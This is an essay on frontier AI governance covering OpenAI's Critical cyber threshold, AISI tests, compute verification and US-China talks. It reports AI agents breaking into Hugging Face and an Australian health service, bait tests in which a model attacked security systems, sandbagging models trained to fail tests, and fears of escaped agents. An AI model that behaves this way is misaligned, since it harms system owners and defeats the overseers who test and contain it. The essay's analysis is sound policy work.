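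OpenAI also tested whether Astra would misbehave without a malicious user. It gave models very hard hacking tasks and left nearby security systems open to attack as bait. Sol, without its production safeguards, attacked these systems in 56% of the tests that imitated the original exercise, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, unless Astra recognised that the systems were bait.

OpenAI's leaders made these decisions on the advice of an internal safety group, with oversight from a board committee. Outsiders could not easily tell how independent the advice was. The Financial Times wrote that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

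In November OpenAI launched a second Critical model, GPT-6.2 Astra. By then, much of the emergency response had become routine. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes protections for research, internal use and public release. The news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* that OpenAI now trains its models in environments cut off from the internet. If a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the work stops automatically, and staff can shut off a research model's output within 35 seconds.

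### What AISI's test added

AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13 and published its results on December 1, about two weeks after the model's launch. AISI built the Zero Energy test with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 100% for its true success rate. Constantin reported that the earlier GPT-6 Astra broke in on all 11 runs it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

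The newer model was also faster and cheaper, typically needing 15.4 hours and $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released less than three months earlier. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. This supports the part of the Critical definition about new kinds of attack.

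Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a setup error gave the model a head start in the test and that no security team was watching the network. Both made the target easier than the Critical definition implies, so they matter more for a capability threshold than the disabled safeguards do.

AISI's support for the Critical rating did not oblige OpenAI to do anything, because the company had already given both models that rating and applied safeguards to them. The test would have mattered more if AISI had found that a model rated High was really Critical. OpenAI would then have had to explain why it was not applying its own rules, although AISI could not have forced it to.

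### Consequences in law

The US government can restrict a model without a threshold, as it did when the Commerce Department blocked Anthropic's models in June 2026. But the department had not said publicly which test results would trigger such an order, so developers could not have planned for it and other governments could not have promised to match it.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is more predictable but voluntary. Its signatories are due to hire outside auditors, who might discover that a company had ignored its own framework. However, a company that misses the deadline or disregards its auditor does not break the law.

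The European Union comes closer to attaching a legal consequence to a crossed threshold. A company that has signed the EU's code of practice would have to answer to the EU AI Office if it released a model above the limit it had set for itself. The Office would then be enforcing the company's own judgement. A result from AISI or the Network does not automatically stop a release in Europe.

Some developers now want governments to do more. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks governments to impose safety and security requirements on developers and to strengthen the public institutions that test models before release. It also supports "pacing the frontier", by which it means using joint action by companies, government incentives and international cooperation to keep safety level with capability. It has promised to publish specific proposals. OpenAI has a commercial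 reason as well as a safety reason to ask for rules that apply to everyone, because they would spare it from slowing down alone.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a conditional AI safety treaty, which would commit governments to an agreed response if a threshold is crossed. Companies made the same kind of if-then commitment in Seoul. The paper reports that many experts consider existing efforts inadequate because they often rely on voluntary promises or broad principles.

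### Safeguards, limits and new lines

So far, crossing the Critical threshold has mainly led to safeguards. The August delays were too expensive to be just a gesture, but they ended within weeks, and OpenAI released both Critical models. It left its thresholds unchanged while it rated Astra, rather than moving them to avoid the rating. The rewritten framework will show whether the next model has to meet a stricter or easier standard.

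If OpenAI releases every Critical model after improving its safeguards, the threshold is a reason to spend more on protection. That may be the right policy if the safeguards work. If they don't, the framework gives OpenAI grounds to stop, but OpenAI itself would have to say that they had failed.

Britain warned its organisations, OpenAI changed its practices, and AISI planned to go on to test leading models from other companies. None of these steps required an agreement between governments. An agreed response would help governments that want to know in advance whether a dangerous model will stay off the market, but the lack of one has not yet stopped them from testing models.

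An automatic response could make testing harder. If a bad result forced a company to stop training, the company would have a reason to refuse the test, choose an institute that tries less hard to draw out the model's capabilities, or delay the test until after release. Governments could prevent this by making tests compulsory, but they would need a new law before they could tie the response to a test result. Testing is currently voluntary, and companies give testers early access partly because the findings don't oblige anyone to act.

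## From one country's response to a limit that binds rivals

The argument that joint testing leads to limits concludes with rival countries promising each other to limit their models' capabilities. A country that limits its models alone loses sales and perhaps its lead, and its rivals' models remain as dangerous as before, so it wants its rivals to limit theirs too.

The earlier steps mainly involve sharing information, for example by giving early access to a model or notice that it has crossed a threshold. If a government learns that a model can break into hospital computer systems, it can use that knowledge even if no other country shares anything in return. In the last step, a government has to restrain its own developers. It gives something up immediately, and the benefit depends largely on what other countries do.

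When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September 2026, he treated sharing information differently from limiting progress. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that companies give embedded evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree to limit the pace of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for its competitors, but Amodei thought that limits on pace would need the rest of the industry and some help from government.

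A country that limits its AI capabilities alone still benefits, because the models that get out of control may be its own, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face's systems. A country that is six months ahead could also pause for six months without falling behind its rivals.

Whether that is enough depends on how long the safety work takes. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland replies that making the risk very small would take many years. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and to resume, slowly, only if China refuses a deal. Amodei rejects a pause in *We Must Pace the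 Frontier, Part 2* (2026), partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

### When keeping the promise pays

A small model with invented numbers can illustrate when a government would keep a mutual limit. Suppose the government has accepted the limit and is thinking of breaking it in secret. Keeping its word is worth 0. If it cheats and nobody finds out, it gains g. If the other side catches it, it loses L, for instance through sanctions or because the rival abandons the limit too. The other side catches cheating with probability p, so on average cheating is worth (1 − p)g − pL. Keeping the promise pays only if this is zero or less, which means:

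p ≥ g/(g + L)

To deter a government with g = 1 and L = 3, the other side has to catch at least one violation in four (p ≥ 0.25). To deter one with g = 3 and L = 1, it has to catch at least three in four (p ≥ 0.75). Inspectors who catch half of all violations would therefore deter the first government but not the second.

If a government believes that the leader takes everything, g rises, because it thinks a secret lead of a few months could decide whether it controls the most important technology in the world or depends on someone else's. L may also fall, because a country that has already won can ignore sanctions. With g = 19 and L = 1, the other side would have to catch 95% of violations.

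The belief is more plausible if AI helps to build better AI, because a small lead could then grow by itself. One of Amodei's two main reasons for wanting a slowdown is that AI has started to help in this way. This makes a limit seem more urgent, but it also makes cheating on the limit more tempting.

But this belief may be wrong. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a marginal advantage in one model would become military domination. Power also depends on manufacturing, energy, alliances and much else. Bauschard also questions whether the leading country would still control an AI strong enough to outweigh all of these. A government persuaded by either point would expect to gain less from cheating, so weaker inspections would be enough to deter it.

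The model assumes both sides have already accepted a limit, and getting them to accept one may be harder. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. If both countries slow down equally, the one behind stays behind. Amodei wants the US to seek coordination with China while keeping US export controls, which Beijing could easily interpret as a plan to keep China second.

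China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call as "fearmongering". In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) say this was probably because of geopolitics, and think the position could change if Chinese companies see more evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. Tests could supply that evidence. Testing seems more likely to bring a limit closer this way than through functional linkage, because a frightened government might want a limit even if its testers could work well without one.

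### What an evaluation cannot verify

Joint testing does much less to help one government catch another cheating. An evaluation shows what a model can do only after someone provides the model for testing. To check that a rival is keeping to a limit, a government needs to know that the rival has no stronger model anywhere. Before OpenAI disclosed in August 2026 that its unreleased Astra model might be Critical, a foreign institute could have tested every model the company had released without learning this.

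Checking that a country is keeping to a limit requires an upper bound on what its AI can do, but a test gives only a lower bound. If a model breaks into a practice network, its developer's country has AI that can do at least that. If the model fails, it might have succeeded with better prompts, or the country might have another model that would have succeeded. Testing more models doesn't solve this if the country chooses which ones to submit.

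A limit also gives developers a reason to want low scores. A company that hopes to impress customers will gladly let testers get the most out of its best model, but one close to a limit could submit an earlier version, train the model to fail certain tasks, or train it further after the testers leave. Testers would have to worry about deliberate deception as well as their own failure to bring out the model's full abilities.

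Embedded evaluators could close part of this gap, because they might come across a model that the company had not declared. But they would see only the company that let them in, so a government that wanted to cheat could train a model elsewhere. The United States and China are also unlikely to let each other's inspectors work inside their leading developers.

### Finding the chips

Governments that want to verify a mutual limit therefore need other technical work, such as counting chips, monitoring data centres and inspecting training. Most proposals start with chips, because developers need huge numbers of them to train the strongest models and few factories can make them. One company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to science advisers to the UN (2025).

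*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would limit the scale of AI training and track AI chips to check that everyone complied. People could keep using today's AI.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes the principle behind such schemes. The parties decide how much computing power someone would need to break the agreement, then verify all computing power above that amount. They can express the amount as a total number of calculations or as calculations per second.

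An example with invented figures shows why speed matters. Suppose the agreement bans training runs above 10²⁶ calculations, and each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second. A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would do 4 × 10¹⁸ a second and reach the limit in 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 290 days. Inspectors who twice a year visited every large building with a suspicious electricity supply would reach it in time. A cluster of 100,000 chips would need only 29 days, so the inspectors could easily arrive too late. But a cluster that size would be much harder to hide.

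Much of the search for hidden chips would be ordinary investigation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests recording who holds each chip as it changes hands, examining information from data-centre suppliers, installing cameras and encouraging whistleblowers. It also suggests that inspectors could check data centres for hidden rooms that might hold undeclared chips, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors check the design of nuclear facilities.

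Inspections for hidden clusters become less useful if developers can spread training over many small sites. If they could train on thousands of consumer devices, methods that monitor AI chips would not detect the training either. *How to Catch a GPU* leaves consumer chips out of its analysis, along with the legal, commercial and sovereignty problems that inspections would cause.

### Checking what the chips do

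Inspectors who have found a data centre still need to know whether it is serving customers or training a forbidden model. They could start with its electricity meter. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) examines what inspectors can learn from a meter when the operator is trying to hide what the data centre is doing. The inspectors see only the total power used, while the operator controls the workload, the number format, the chip speed and what the machines do when idle.

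Suppose a data centre draws 100 megawatts, and its operator attributes 70 to declared work and 30 to cooling and idle machines. If cooling and idle machines need only 20, the operator can use the other 10 for secret training without changing the meter reading. The operator could also declare work that never ran. A power meter can't confirm that declared work ran, so the analysis assumes that it did.

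Another approach is to record the data that enters and leaves a cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to do this without requiring chips that both sides trust, which matters because each government may suspect the other of tampering. The records would provide evidence of what the cluster did, but inspectors would still have to decide whether the work complied with the agreement, and they would need other methods to find undeclared clusters.

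Other researchers are designing a complete system for inspecting declared data centres. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, by nacicankaya, describes a system in which the operator would declare its work and inspectors would check it. The inspectors would use devices added to the existing building and a separate group of computers built to limit how much information can leave them. The designers had mostly agreed on a first version but had not yet published the details.

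### How soon verification could work

Some of the tools already exist. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sorted 20 mechanisms by feasibility, and the table lists the main ones.

| Purpose | Usable now | Still needs research |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Cloud records, power meters, trade data | Meters on chips that count calculations |
| Verification | Physical inspection | Proof that a particular training run took place |
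| Enforcement | Export controls, cutting off cloud access | Off-switches built into chips |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates the three tools in the right-hand column as the most necessary for verifying a treaty. It classes some other ideas, such as cryptographic control shared among several parties, as speculative.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* estimates that governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would need special-purpose hardware in the data centres and a separate data centre, which both sides had verified, where they could run checks without exposing private information. The prospects for verifying rules on AI in mobile devices such as weapons are much worse, partly because governments would resist detailed controls on them.

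Governments may not have to wait for better tools. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, accept that many ideal solutions are not yet feasible, but argue that physical inspections and other kinds of access can often replace them. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that low-tech monitoring would be enough if governments had the political will for a slowdown. The article also describes sceptics' worry that China could fake its workloads by extracting secret keys from chips or altering their data with lasers. Tools that resist such attacks may take years to develop.

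Part of this disagreement is about what share of violations inspectors need to catch. Cameras and regular visits might well be enough to catch one in four, but a state's ability to fake workloads is a serious problem if inspectors need to catch 95%. Low-tech methods also require governments to reveal more, because a person walking around a data centre sees things that a sealed device would not report.

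Combining methods would raise the chance of catching a violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* identifies six largely independent approaches, including features built into chips, devices attached to them and information from staff. If each had a 20% chance of catching a violation, independently of the others, together they would have a 74% chance (1 − 0.8⁶), almost enough when g = 3 and L = 1. But a government that moved its chips to a secret military site might escape several of these methods at once.

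The field of verification is still small. In August, *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) described a small group of engineers working on the technology. Leicht and Singer call the science of verification "nascent" and say it isn't yet clear what is technically possible.

Evaluation would still be useful under a limit based on chips. As training methods improve, a cap that is safe one year may be too high the next. Governments could use joint tests to decide when to lower it, but they would need inspectors to find out whether anyone was exceeding it.

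### What rivals could safely study together

Rivals might find it easier to cooperate on verification than on testing. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers four risks of sharing safety research. Sharing might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival in particular, expose other sensitive information, or give someone an opportunity for sabotage. The paper judges that cooperating on verification research and writing shared protocols, such as standards for reporting incidents, would be less challenging than cooperating on evaluation or shared infrastructure.

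The risk that joint testing could advance a rival's capabilities comes mainly from elicitation, because the techniques that draw out a model's abilities for a test can also make the model more useful. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to think step by step, which greatly improved performance on many tasks and later became part of the standard instructions for some reasoning models. A developer who wants a model to have a dangerous ability can also use a precise test of that ability as a guide.

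Testing carries other risks. Evaluating cyberattacks may require a government to reveal sensitive information. In a joint exercise, each side may also need privileged access to models and testing systems, which it could then sabotage.

Governments can reduce these risks by choosing harmless subjects, such as whether a model produces false or biased content. They could also share the software that runs tests while keeping their elicitation methods secret. But the abilities that rivals could most safely test together matter least for a limit.

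It is hard to say how much a rival would gain from joint testing. Developers can learn many elicitation techniques from published papers, so an institute gives away little by sharing those. Methods for bringing out a model's ability to attack networks or design pathogens are more valuable, and sharing them would help the rival even if no limit followed. That risk is a good reason for an American official who doubts that China would ever accept a limit to avoid joint testing of dangerous capabilities.

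Research on verification is less likely to make AI more powerful, because it usually confirms a claim a developer has already made, such as how much computing power a training run used. But inspectors could learn about a data centre's hardware, weaknesses and security systems. A rival that helped design the monitoring equipment could also insert a backdoor, a hidden way to make the equipment report compliance when the rival was cheating.

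Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. Some devices could monitor chips without needing details about them. Governments can also restrict what inspectors see, as they did in the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over one another's territory but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

This favourable judgement applies to research, and installing the results in a rival's data centres would be far more intrusive. Still, it suggests that rivals could start with verification instead of joint evaluation, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the Joint Verification Experiment on nuclear tests. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers, so researchers in the two countries already have working relationships to build on. Shih, Song and colleagues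 (2026) argue in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that verification could let the two countries cooperate on more, because each would be more confident that the other was keeping its commitments.

### Competing companies and antitrust law

AI companies have a similar problem, because a company that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals. Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by carrying on, although all would do better if everyone stopped.

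Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on September 12, the day Amodei published his plan. But companies face a legal obstacle that governments do not. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors that would leave customers worse off. Felstead (2026) had warned in June, in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, that this law might prevent the coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic had raised as a possibility.

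Amodei asked the government to help the companies talk, or at least to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that companies do not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law before starting work on safety.

Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They rely mainly on the public statements of September 12, but also cite the employees' statement from July. They hope to represent paying subscribers across the United States.

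The subscribers accept that a company may slow down on its own, and that companies may ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption, but they object to private agreements among competitors. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, argues that leaving safety to such agreements would itself be dangerous.

It is doubtful that there was an agreement. Three days before the lawsuit, Leicht and Singer wrote that the industry had barely engaged with Amodei's ideas and still had to settle what a slower pace meant. But even a weak lawsuit can make companies cautious about discussing a slowdown.

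An antitrust exemption also has little political support. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said there was "no world" in which he would give one to such powerful companies, and President Trump rejected the calls for regulation. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. The suspicion is understandable, because companies that are allowed to discuss how fast to improve their products could use those discussions to limit competition.

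Congress could solve the problem without a waiver by ordering every American developer to slow down. The companies would not need a private agreement, and the government could punish any that cheated. No authority can impose and enforce such an order on both the United States and China. A domestic law would leave Chinese developers free to continue, and Leicht and Singer warn that the risk would remain almost as great if even one major developer refused to slow down.

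### If defences keep pace

Some people think that limits are unnecessary if defences improve as quickly as the dangers grow. Amodei does want a slower pace, but he also expects AI to be among the best tools for defending against careless or malicious uses of AI. Companies can help by giving defenders their strongest models first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. This approach appeals to governments mainly because it doesn't require a rival to promise anything.

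Whether a head start protects defenders against cyberattacks depends on how quickly they make repairs. Suppose attackers get a comparable model five months after the defenders. A hospital that needs three months to repair its systems will be ready, but one that needs eight will be exposed for three months. Axios quotes one person at OpenAI who supports a slowdown to give society enough time to "harden". But if the attackers' model comes from another country, an American slowdown won't give the hospital more time unless that country slows down too.

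Defence is also less promising against a new virus or a model that escapes its developer's control before any defender has seen it. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet.

For cyberattacks, though, a government could reasonably decide to rely on its defences. It would then have a strong interest in joint testing, because it could use accurate test results to decide which systems to repair first. But it would have much less reason to negotiate a limit.

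## How governments keep testing separate from limits

Governments that want to test AI together without limiting it can arrange the work so that the question of limits rarely comes up. They can confine their institutes to measurement, exchange information without bargaining, keep their own rules secret, leave the talks to officials who don't run tests, or test a rival's models without the rival. If someone raises the question anyway, a leader can reject limits. Governments have used all of these methods, and several examples come from the talks that the United States and China began in 2026.

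### A mandate to measure

An institute whose only job is measurement can report that a model is dangerous and leave the response to someone else. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes moved closer to this role in December 2025, when its members met in San Diego and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. The British and American institutes had dropped "safety" from their own names earlier that year.

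In its press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the British government explained the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement, to keep up with the pace of AI development. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said the Network would make trust "the foundation of progress". The government wanted better tests mainly because it believed people have to trust AI before they will adopt it. Adam Beaumont, then AISI's interim director, promised to help partners develop rigorous and practical tests. Neither man mentioned limits on AI capabilities.

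The change was smaller than the Network's new name suggests. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) describes the Network's original mission as sharing research on AI's risks and capabilities and building best practices for testing. The Network never had the power to restrict a model, so the change took no such power away. But the new name makes it easier for an institute to avoid judging whether a model is safe. If a safety institute reports that a model can break into a hospital's computers, journalists will ask whether the model is safe to release. A measurement institute can more easily reply that this is for someone else to decide.

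A narrow mandate may also reassure governments that fear what a first step will lead to, as some did in the Amsterdam Treaty negotiations. MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution, want any global forum that grows out of the US–China talks to stay "rigidly non-regulatory".

### Secret rules and one-sided tests

Governments can also avoid shared rules by keeping their own rules secret. The White House has not published its framework for testing American models. The Center for American Progress calls the framework a de facto licensing system and reports that critics have sued to force its publication.

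China's state broadcaster made a similar complaint in its post on the conditions for talks, arguing that the United States should investigate its own companies, make their rules public and submit them to outside audits before asking China to restrict model releases. The secrecy therefore gives Beijing a reason not to go first, and leaves Washington with no public rule for China to match. The administration may have had other reasons for the secrecy, such as protecting classified tests.

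One-sided testing is easier when the rival publishes its models. CAISI and AISI needed no help from Moonshot AI or the Chinese government to test Kimi K3, for example. CAISI had also tested models from DeepSeek, another Chinese company, in 2025. American officials could learn how well a Chinese model attacks computer networks without asking Beijing for anything or offering anything in return.

Such findings can lead governments to compete as easily as to cooperate. After Kimi K3 came out, White House officials accused Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then raised the possibility of sanctions against Chinese AI companies (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). Xiao, deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warned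 that repeated retaliation could undermine the talks.

China can't test the strongest American models in the same way, because those models run on their developers' servers. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos, and the company's programme for sharing the model with defenders included no Chinese institutions. China therefore has more to gain from joint testing, which may be one reason the idea came up on the Chinese side.

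The American advantage would shrink if Chinese developers stopped publishing their weights. In July, Xi Jinping called for AI that is "secure and controllable", and the Center for American Progress notes that some experts took this to mean Beijing might restrict open models. If it did, American testers would need China's consent to examine its best systems thoroughly, and an agreement on access would be much harder to avoid.

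### How the talks began

The United States and China had tried official talks on AI once before, in Geneva in May 2024. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026), Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment explains that the United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, but China sent foreign-policy specialists who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. The two governments did not hold another official dialogue on AI for more than two years.

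MacCarthy and Schonander trace the revival to Anthropic's announcement of Mythos on April 7, 2026. If they are right, what one company said about its own model did more to bring the governments together than any joint test.

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to new intergovernmental talks when they met in Beijing in May, and China's foreign ministry confirmed the agreement on May 19. Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices for keeping powerful models away from non-state actors.

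Before the dialogue began, Bessent ruled out the most ambitious outcome, a pause. "We can't pause," he said on September 8. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The American side instead suggested asking AI companies in both countries to "police themselves" and share information to prevent cyberattacks, according to reporting cited by the Center for American Progress.

Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington. In Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a spokesman for China's commerce ministry says their AI discussion was part of the eighth round of economic and trade consultations and was the first AI dialogue held under that arrangement, which also covers tariffs and investment. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as candid, in-depth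 and constructive, a standard diplomatic phrase that reveals little about their content.

The US Treasury does not test AI models, and China's commerce ministry is not known for testing them either. Bessent could promise to exchange views, but he could not offer access to a model or define a danger threshold without other departments and the companies. Neither government is known to have chosen its negotiators for this reason. Bessent and He already ran the trade talks, and according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026), Bessent said Trump had directed the AI dialogue. Senior officials whom a leader trusts may get more done than engineers without that trust.

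Officials who negotiate tariffs and AI in the same talks may be tempted to offer concessions on one in return for concessions on the other. MacCarthy and Schonander want technical experts from the relevant agencies to join senior officials at the talks, partly so that political and trade disputes don't dominate as they did in Geneva.

### What the leaders agreed in September

Xi visited Washington from September 23 to 25. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* that officials had announced the plan for an alert line before the leaders met.

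The two governments' accounts of the summit nearly match. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, quotes the White House as announcing a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026". The White House also announced a communication channel for incidents. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), calls the forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and says the next exchange is due "in November". The ministry lists AI seventh of eight items.

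Neither government's description of the dialogue mentions testing, thresholds or limits. Lonergan compares the arrangements to the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, voluntary steps the United States and the Soviet Union took to make accidents and misunderstandings less dangerous. She does not consider them arms control, because they have no means of enforcement or verification and would not restrain either country's AI.

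Trump agreed to the alert system but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

### Which incidents, and what happens next

Neither government has said publicly which incidents would trigger an alert. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) noted this the day after the summit, and it was still true in mid-November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that nobody has said who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert.

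Recent events show why it matters how the two governments define what they must report to each other. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, but not into those of the Chinese government. In June, another OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service, so the victim was in a third country. In August, OpenAI announced that Astra might have reached its Critical threshold, which was a warning about an ability rather than an incident. If only incidents must be reported, neither government has to tell the other that one of its companies has built a model that can break into well-defended networks.

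Chinese and American security experts have focused on accidents that look like attacks. In AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), members of an unofficial dialogue between the two countries consider an AI system that interferes with a nuclear command network. The affected country might have only minutes to decide whether the other government was responsible. Xiao would use communication channels for a wider range of events, including unexpected behaviour by advanced models, large failures of critical infrastructure and newly discovered vulnerabilities.

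A calculation with invented numbers shows why the two sides need the same definition. Suppose a Chinese AI agent attacks an American power company, and officials in Washington think it equally likely that Beijing ordered the attack and that a company lost control of the agent. Suppose that after a deliberate attack, Beijing would falsely report an accident three times in ten. The table gives the chance that the attack was deliberate, depending on the share of real accidents that Beijing reports.

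| What Washington receives | Beijing reports 90% of accidents | Beijing reports 50% of accidents |
|---|---|---|
| An alert | 25% | 38% |
| No alert | 88% | 58% |

If Beijing reports nearly all accidents, an alert is reassuring and silence is alarming. Both are less informative if the two governments define an incident differently and Beijing reports only half of what Washington considers accidents. The most dangerous case is when Washington believes that Beijing reports 90% of accidents but it really reports 50%. Officials will then take silence to mean an 88% chance of an attack, when the true chance is 58%. A badly defined channel could therefore make retaliation more likely than no channel at all, because without one officials would have kept their estimate at 50%.

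According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche raised a similar concern in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, writing that the countries lack both shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond. The governments also depend on companies to tell them about incidents. Information Age reported in November that the Australian government did not learn of the June intrusion until September. A direct line between capitals can't make up for a delay like that.

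Incident alerts are one part of the talks where a first agreement works badly without a second, because the alerts won't mean much unless the governments share a threshold for incidents. But crossing that threshold would only lead to a message, and the sender's companies could carry on building models as before. The governments might also promise to shut down any agent that is attacking the other country. Most would want to do that anyway, and it would stop one runaway system without restricting the next model.

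Even a well-defined channel can fail if nobody answers. The Center for American Progress supports an "AI red phone" despite the mixed record of earlier hotlines between the two countries.

### Testing practices, new chip controls and Shenzhen

Bessent brought testing into the dialogue on November 10, when he told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge of the technology. The offer was significant because the US government had tried in September to delay even Britain's access to new models.

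Exchanging practices requires much less trust than testing together, since neither side has to hand over a model. EconoTimes notes that China's public summary of the September agreement did not list testing before release as a subject, so Bessent may have been describing an American agenda. It also quotes Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow, as saying that cooperation might start with sharing limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive.

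Six days later, in the week Trump and Xi were to meet again, the Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced AI chips. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the new controls also cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Xiao had advised both governments in September to avoid new technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), analysts list the chip curbs among the threats to the improvement in relations.

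Chip controls let the United States try to limit what China can build without accepting a limit itself. MacCarthy and Schonander describe this as the purpose of export controls. A government that expects these controls to work has less reason to offer its rival a mutual limit, which would also restrain its own companies. Bessent said after the summit that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

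Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, during a summit of Asia-Pacific countries. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, though he accepted that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. Xi asked for the two countries to coordinate against security risks and keep AI under human control. According to the Chinese foreign ministry, Trump also called for cooperation, but its account describes no specific safety mechanism that the two agreed on.

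It is unclear whether the governments have held another round of the dialogue since September. As of November 17 they had not announced a date for the round promised for that month, and by early December it was not known to have taken place. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the governments may count the leaders' conversation there as a round. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

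### Humans in military decisions

The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be allowed to take major military action by itself. These two rules don't quite match. A ship that automatically shoots down an incoming missile would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. The Chinese account is less specific, so it is also hard to tell how firmly Beijing considers itself bound.

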